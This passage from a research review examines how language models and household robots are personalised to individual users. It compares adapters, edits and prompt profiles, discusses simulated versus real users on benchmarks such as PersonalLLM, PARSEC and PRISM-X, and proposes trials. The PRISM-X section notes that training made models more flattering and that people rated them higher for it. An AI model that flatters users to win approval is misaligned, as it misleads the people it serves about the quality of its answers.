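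Two results support changing the model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters improved considerably on the best prompt, and in Personalization Editing, the best edits did far better on implicit questions than a preference in the prompt. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each value, so a provider would store 19 of them and choose among them by reading the user's profile. This supports a shared set of adapters much more than separate weights for Leila. Their study also treats values as stable, so it doesn't test whether a system can drop a value.

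Training one set of weights for all users can make a model better at using what each user says, without storing anything about an individual. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on conversations in which the answer respected an earlier preference. On topics that were not in the training data, the fine-tuned model followed preferences better without a reminder than the original model did with retrieval. The training conversations had at most ten unrelated turns between the preference and the question, but the improvement carried over to conversations of about 70 turns.

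An experiment that could decide between the camps would give the same current model the same statements from the same users in five ways:

1. a short profile attached to every request, with a reminder to use it
2. the same profile, reduced to the parts that a classifier considers relevant
3. an adapter or a set of edits for each user
4. the short profile together with the adapter or edits
5. the short profile, read by a shared model that has been fine-tuned to use profiles

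For each fact, the researchers would ask the model about it directly, then make a request that depends on the fact but doesn't mention it. They would check both what the model acknowledged and what it did. They would also include requests where the fact should make no difference, such as dinner for a friend who doesn't have the user's allergy. Finally, the user would withdraw the fact, and the researchers would repeat all the requests.

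In Huang and colleagues' long conversations, the user stated each preference only once. If editing lost its advantage when the user's profile was included with every request, the advantage would have come from where the information appeared, and there would be little reason to maintain separate weights for each user. The case for changing the weights would be much stronger if edited models still followed the user's preferences more often and could also stop using a fact the user had withdrawn.

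To be 95% confident that a system violates a user's allergy restrictions in fewer than 1 in 100 requests, researchers would need to see it handle about 300 requests in a row without a violation.

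## Do methods tested on invented users work for real people?

Most tests of whether models act on what they know about a user rely on invented people like Leila. Someone developing a new method may need thousands of judgements every time they change it, and would have to find and pay real people for each round. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that simulated feedback costs about a fiftieth as much as feedback from crowdworkers. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also mentions collections of Reddit and Twitter posts that would suit this research but that nobody can release publicly for privacy reasons.

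Methods are easy to test on invented users because the right answers are known. If an invented user named Leila can't eat peanuts, a program can check every dinner order against that fact. A real person may not be sure what they want, or may choose differently tomorrow. A method that succeeds with invented users may therefore work less well for real people, because its success may depend on users being clear and consistent.

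### How researchers build simulated users

The simplest simulated user is a set of written rules, as in TidyBot's test scenarios and ADAPT's breakfast preferences. A more flexible method is to write a persona and have a language model choose between answers as that person would. But a persona leaves many preferences unspecified. Singh and colleagues give the example of a persona that doesn't mention diet, so the model chooses vegan cake recipes in one comparison and steakhouses in another.

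Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, create users without describing them at all. They start with ten existing reward models, which often disagree about which of several good answers is best, and give each user $i$ a different set of weights:

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

$\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$ is the score that reward model $b$ gives to answer $y$, and the user prefers the answer with the highest weighted total. Suppose there are only two reward models. The first scores a brief answer 3 and a detailed one 1, while the second scores them 0 and 4. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers the brief answer, by 2.4 to 1.6, while a user with weights of 0.5 each prefers the detailed one, by 2.5 to 1.5.

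The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how much the users differ. If α is very small, nearly every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models, and if it is large, every user resembles the average of all ten.

Zollo and colleagues had 1,000 of these users choose among eight answers to each prompt, all from strong language models. A majority chose the same answer for only about half of the prompts. With 1,000 written personas, a majority agreed on close to 90% of the prompts. This comparison may be unfair to personas, because a single reward model produced all of their choices and its scores may hardly depend on the persona's description.

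The random weights guarantee the variety among users that Kang's user-diversity theorem requires, but they don't make the users realistic. Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users' answers to opinion questions with those of the American public. The similarity score was 0.839, where 1 would be a perfect match, and no language model in the original study of these questions had scored as high. This suggests that the simulated population as a whole has a plausible spread of opinions, but not that any one user resembles a real person, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that any does. The weights are also never negative, so if all ten reward models prefer the pad thai with peanuts, every user made from them does too, which means the method could not produce Leila.

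### Disagreement by design

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of learning preferences on two synthetic datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, and one from real people, TL;DR. The invented users in P-SOUPS have opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. In PersonalLLM, eight reward models serve as the users. TL;DR contains real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

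| Dataset | Users | Comparisons on which anyone disagreed | How often the majority's choice matched each user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 invented | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 invented | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 81–87% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, every method except retrieval did about equally well, including a reward model with no information about the user. Dong and colleagues estimate that people are at most about 90% consistent with themselves. If so, personalisation could improve on the majority's choice by only 3 to 9 percentage points on TL;DR. It could add 41 to 49 points on P-SOUPS, whose invented users never contradict themselves. A large gain on P-SOUPS therefore mostly reflects how much disagreement its designers created between users.

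Results on TL;DR probably understate the value of personalisation, because people's tastes differ less about summaries than about films or restaurants, and five annotators are too few to represent a population. Invented users may also exaggerate the harm that personalisation does. Training a reward model for each user lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20% with synthetic data, but hardly changed them with data from TL;DR's real annotators.

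### PARSEC and real people's shelves

Tidying is a sharper test because a person's own arrangement shows where they put each object. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, hired online workers to arrange household objects in 15 simple virtual environments, including pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one environment. The resulting benchmark, PARSEC, contains 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object by 72 people. The researchers turned these arrangements into about 110,000 test cases by removing different combinations of objects, but the cases still represent only 72 people's habits.

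One paper compared how five people arranged a fridge with the arrangements of two invented users, who followed written rules such as putting produce on the middle shelf. The real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next, and the similarity between people varied more. One fridge is a small sample, but the paper also illustrates the inconsistency with the example of a person who puts a jar of peanut butter on different shelves at different times, though they like to keep it near the bread.

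In each test case, a robot's planning system has access to one person's earlier arrangements and to what is already on the shelves, and it must put away the remaining objects. A placement counts as correct only if the object goes on the same surface that person used.

Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, ContextSortLM, has a language model write rules for each earlier arrangement. A second step merges the rules into a structured record, which can list several acceptable places for one kind of object. The language model then completes a short program that begins with commands for the objects already on the shelves, so it can continue the existing pattern.

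| System | Information about the user | Correct placements |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current contents | 59% |
| APRICOT, without questions | Earlier arrangements and current contents | 53% |
| TidyBot variant | One earlier arrangement, picked at random | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current contents only | 37% |
| Collaborative filtering | Earlier arrangements | 28% |
| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements | 28% |

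The top three systems use a language model and were not trained on PARSEC. NeatNet learned from about five people per environment, far fewer than the 67 in its original study. Collaborative filtering did no better when it could learn from several environments.

### Why 44% is not a collapse from 91.2%

TidyBot put 91.2% of new objects in the right place in its own written test, while a variant scored 44% with real people in PARSEC. Real people may not account for the whole gap, because the two tests differ in several other ways. Wu and colleagues wrote TidyBot's scenarios so that a short rule could explain them, with two example objects for every receptacle. The variant in PARSEC worked from one random arrangement, which might not show where a given kind of object goes, and it ignored what was already on the shelves.

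Exact matching also counts some acceptable placements as mistakes. If someone puts mugs on either of two identical shelves without preferring one, a robot that has learned this perfectly will match the recorded shelf only half the time when the cabinet is empty. The PARSEC results suggest that this matters, because when the shelves were nearly empty, all the systems were better at putting the right objects together than at choosing the right surface for them.

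The language model probably does not explain the lower score, since PARSEC used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and the original TidyBot used an older GPT-3. ContextSortLM's 59% is the most useful figure for judging current methods, because that system allows for loose preferences. But Ramachandruni and Chernova do not report how often people repeat their own placements, so the highest score a robot could reasonably achieve is unknown.

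They also asked 108 online raters to judge 36 test cases in which four systems had proposed different arrangements. Each rater studied the person's earlier arrangements, then identified any proposals that matched that person's preferences perfectly. The table gives the share of raters who approved each system's proposal:

| System | Identical shelves in a column | Identical shelves in a grid | Several kinds of surface |
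|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| APRICOT, without questions | 45.2% | 43.2% | 7.1% |
| TidyBot variant | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| ConSOR | 26.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| None of the four | 16.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |

Raters rejected all four proposals about one time in six. But a family's robot would use only one of these systems, and none satisfied raters much more than 60% of the time in any kind of environment. When ranking the proposals, raters tolerated most variations and objected mainly when an unsuitable object took up a place with a particular purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. As in TidyBot's survey, the raters were judging on behalf of a stranger, and some of those who rejected all four proposals said the person's preferences were unclear.

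In a later test on PARSEC, reported in June 2026, Collin and Ayub found that APOLLO, which refers uncertain decisions to a language model, placed 61% of objects correctly, compared with 59% for ContextSortLM. APOLLO's small personal model, trained only on a few arrangements by one person, also reached 59% by itself. Since such different systems all score about 60%, people's inconsistency may be part of what limits them. A current language model might still do better, especially with shelves in a grid, which GPT-4-based systems had difficulty representing.

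Invented users are not always easier to satisfy. APOLLO scored 39% on its own synthetic benchmark, lower than its score on PARSEC, though the synthetic test is also harder in other ways.

### What people say guides their arrangements

Invented users whose preferences are written as rules usually sort things by category, but real people often have other reasons for where they put things. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate how much four considerations had guided them: whether an object fits naturally in a space, is easy to reach in everyday use, belongs with the things around it, and is where other people would expect to find it. Participants rated natural fit and everyday convenience above the other two.

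They also disagreed a lot about where things go. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a scene with ten objects, this means two people put only about four in the same place. The overlap was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), where fewer conventions apply.

Fashae and colleagues turned each consideration into a score and used a participant's ratings as weights. This has the same form as a PersonalLLM user, except that the weights come from a real person. They tested a planner that maximised the weighted total on four selected participants. It put 80% and 90% of objects where the two participants in the kitchen scene had put them, but only 40% and 60% for the two in the living room, where it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both people. Four hand-picked cases can't show how well the method works in general,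 but they suggest that a short questionnaire can provide useful information about a real person.

Some participants also gave reasons that none of the four scores would capture, such as their height or having a toddler at home. An invented user defined by written rules has personal facts like these only if the researcher thinks to include them.

### Training on invented users, testing on real ones

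The best case for simulated users comes from few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO). Singh and colleagues trained a small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, on the choices of 1,500 invented people who varied in age, gender and region. In each training example, the model sees a few of one user's choices and predicts another. Training across many users teaches it to infer a new person's taste from a few choices.

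The researchers wanted their invented users to be varied and consistent. To get varied answers, they had a language model list several viewpoints on a question and write an answer from each. To make the users consistent, they looked for choices that a persona left open. A language model then picked an answer at random and added a detail to the persona that would explain it. This cut the average entropy of a choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is roughly like going from a user who picks the same answer 66% of the time to one who picks it 97% of the time. Few real people are so predictable, but the consistency gives the model a clear pattern to learn.

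Fifty real people chose between pairs of answers to nine questions. For 11 new questions, they compared an answer that FSPO had personalised to those choices with one from another model. The researchers kept the answers similar in length, format and number of viewpoints. Participants preferred FSPO's answers 68.2% of the time against the original model and 72.3% of the time against a model fine-tuned on the synthetic data without personalisation.

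Simulated users preferred FSPO to the original model 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when FSPO first wrote a description of the user. FSPO's advantage over the 50% expected by chance was therefore 18 percentage points with real people and 33 to 40 with simulated users. This is good evidence that training on invented users can help real people, though the advantage was only about half as large for real people.

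The human study does not show how much of the benefit came from personalisation. With simulated users, a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences beat the original model 72.4% of the time. Singh and colleagues did not test that model with real people or show participants answers personalised to someone else. Some of FSPO's success may therefore come from answers that nearly everyone likes better.

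### The same people, two years later

PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings, makes it possible to separate these effects. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries stated their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They gave 68,371 ratings, about 46 each, and every rating is linked to the person who gave it. The sample includes only English speakers and still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Many of the conversations are about values or controversies, so they provide little evidence about which recipes people like or how they arrange their cupboards.

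Singh and colleagues also trained FSPO on PRISM. Its predictions of which answer people preferred were correct 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. This difference supports personalisation. However, P-GenRM, a larger model, reached only 68.1% on the same dataset, so the studies probably set up the task differently.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 took part. They talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. A third was trained with DPO on the pooled PRISM ratings. The fourth had similar training but also used a vector learned from the participant's own ratings.

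| Model | Chosen as the best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a vector for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Prompting did badly largely because it led to shorter answers, and the models were small, so its poor results aren't strong evidence against using profiles in current assistants. Training also made the models more flattering, which participants rated higher, so higher ratings from real people don't prove that a model serves them better.

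The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants did, but they picked the real person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When GPT-4o read that person's real conversations, the figure rose to 40%, but the simulated participants then ranked the pooled model slightly ahead of the individually trained one. For comparison, real participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

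When the simulated participants held their own conversations, they also ranked the first model listed as the best 45% of the time, and the last 7% of the time. They favoured topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion. The simulator, GPT-4o, is an old model, and newer ones may imitate people more accurately. On this evidence, simulated users can help researchers reject a poor method early, but cannot show whether a method has learned what one person wants.

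### A trial that could settle the question

PRISM-X comes closest to a fair test because people judged models trained on their own past choices, but its sessions averaged less than an hour. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) calls for data from users who keep returning and whose preferences change over time. Live tests of recommenders and home robots involve real users, but they mostly measure clicks, viewing time, sales or how long a robot works without remote control.

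A better trial would run for months in people's own homes or accounts. Each person would use three versions of a system, in random order and without knowing which was which: one personalised to them, one personalised to a stranger, and one trained on pooled data. If people liked the stranger's version as much as their own, the benefit would not come from personalisation. With a robot, researchers could also count how many objects the family moved within a day of the robot placing them. Asking people to arrange the same objects twice, a few weeks apart, would show how accurate a robot could be at best. Researchers would need to count violations of facts such as allergies separately.

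Such a trial would need many judgements. Among PRISM-X participants who chose one of the two fine-tuned models as giving the best first reply, 52.7% chose the individually trained one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that small at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,600 direct comparisons, and more if each person's answers tend to be similar. Fifty people would each need to make about 52 comparisons, too many for a single survey but only two or three a day over three weeks.
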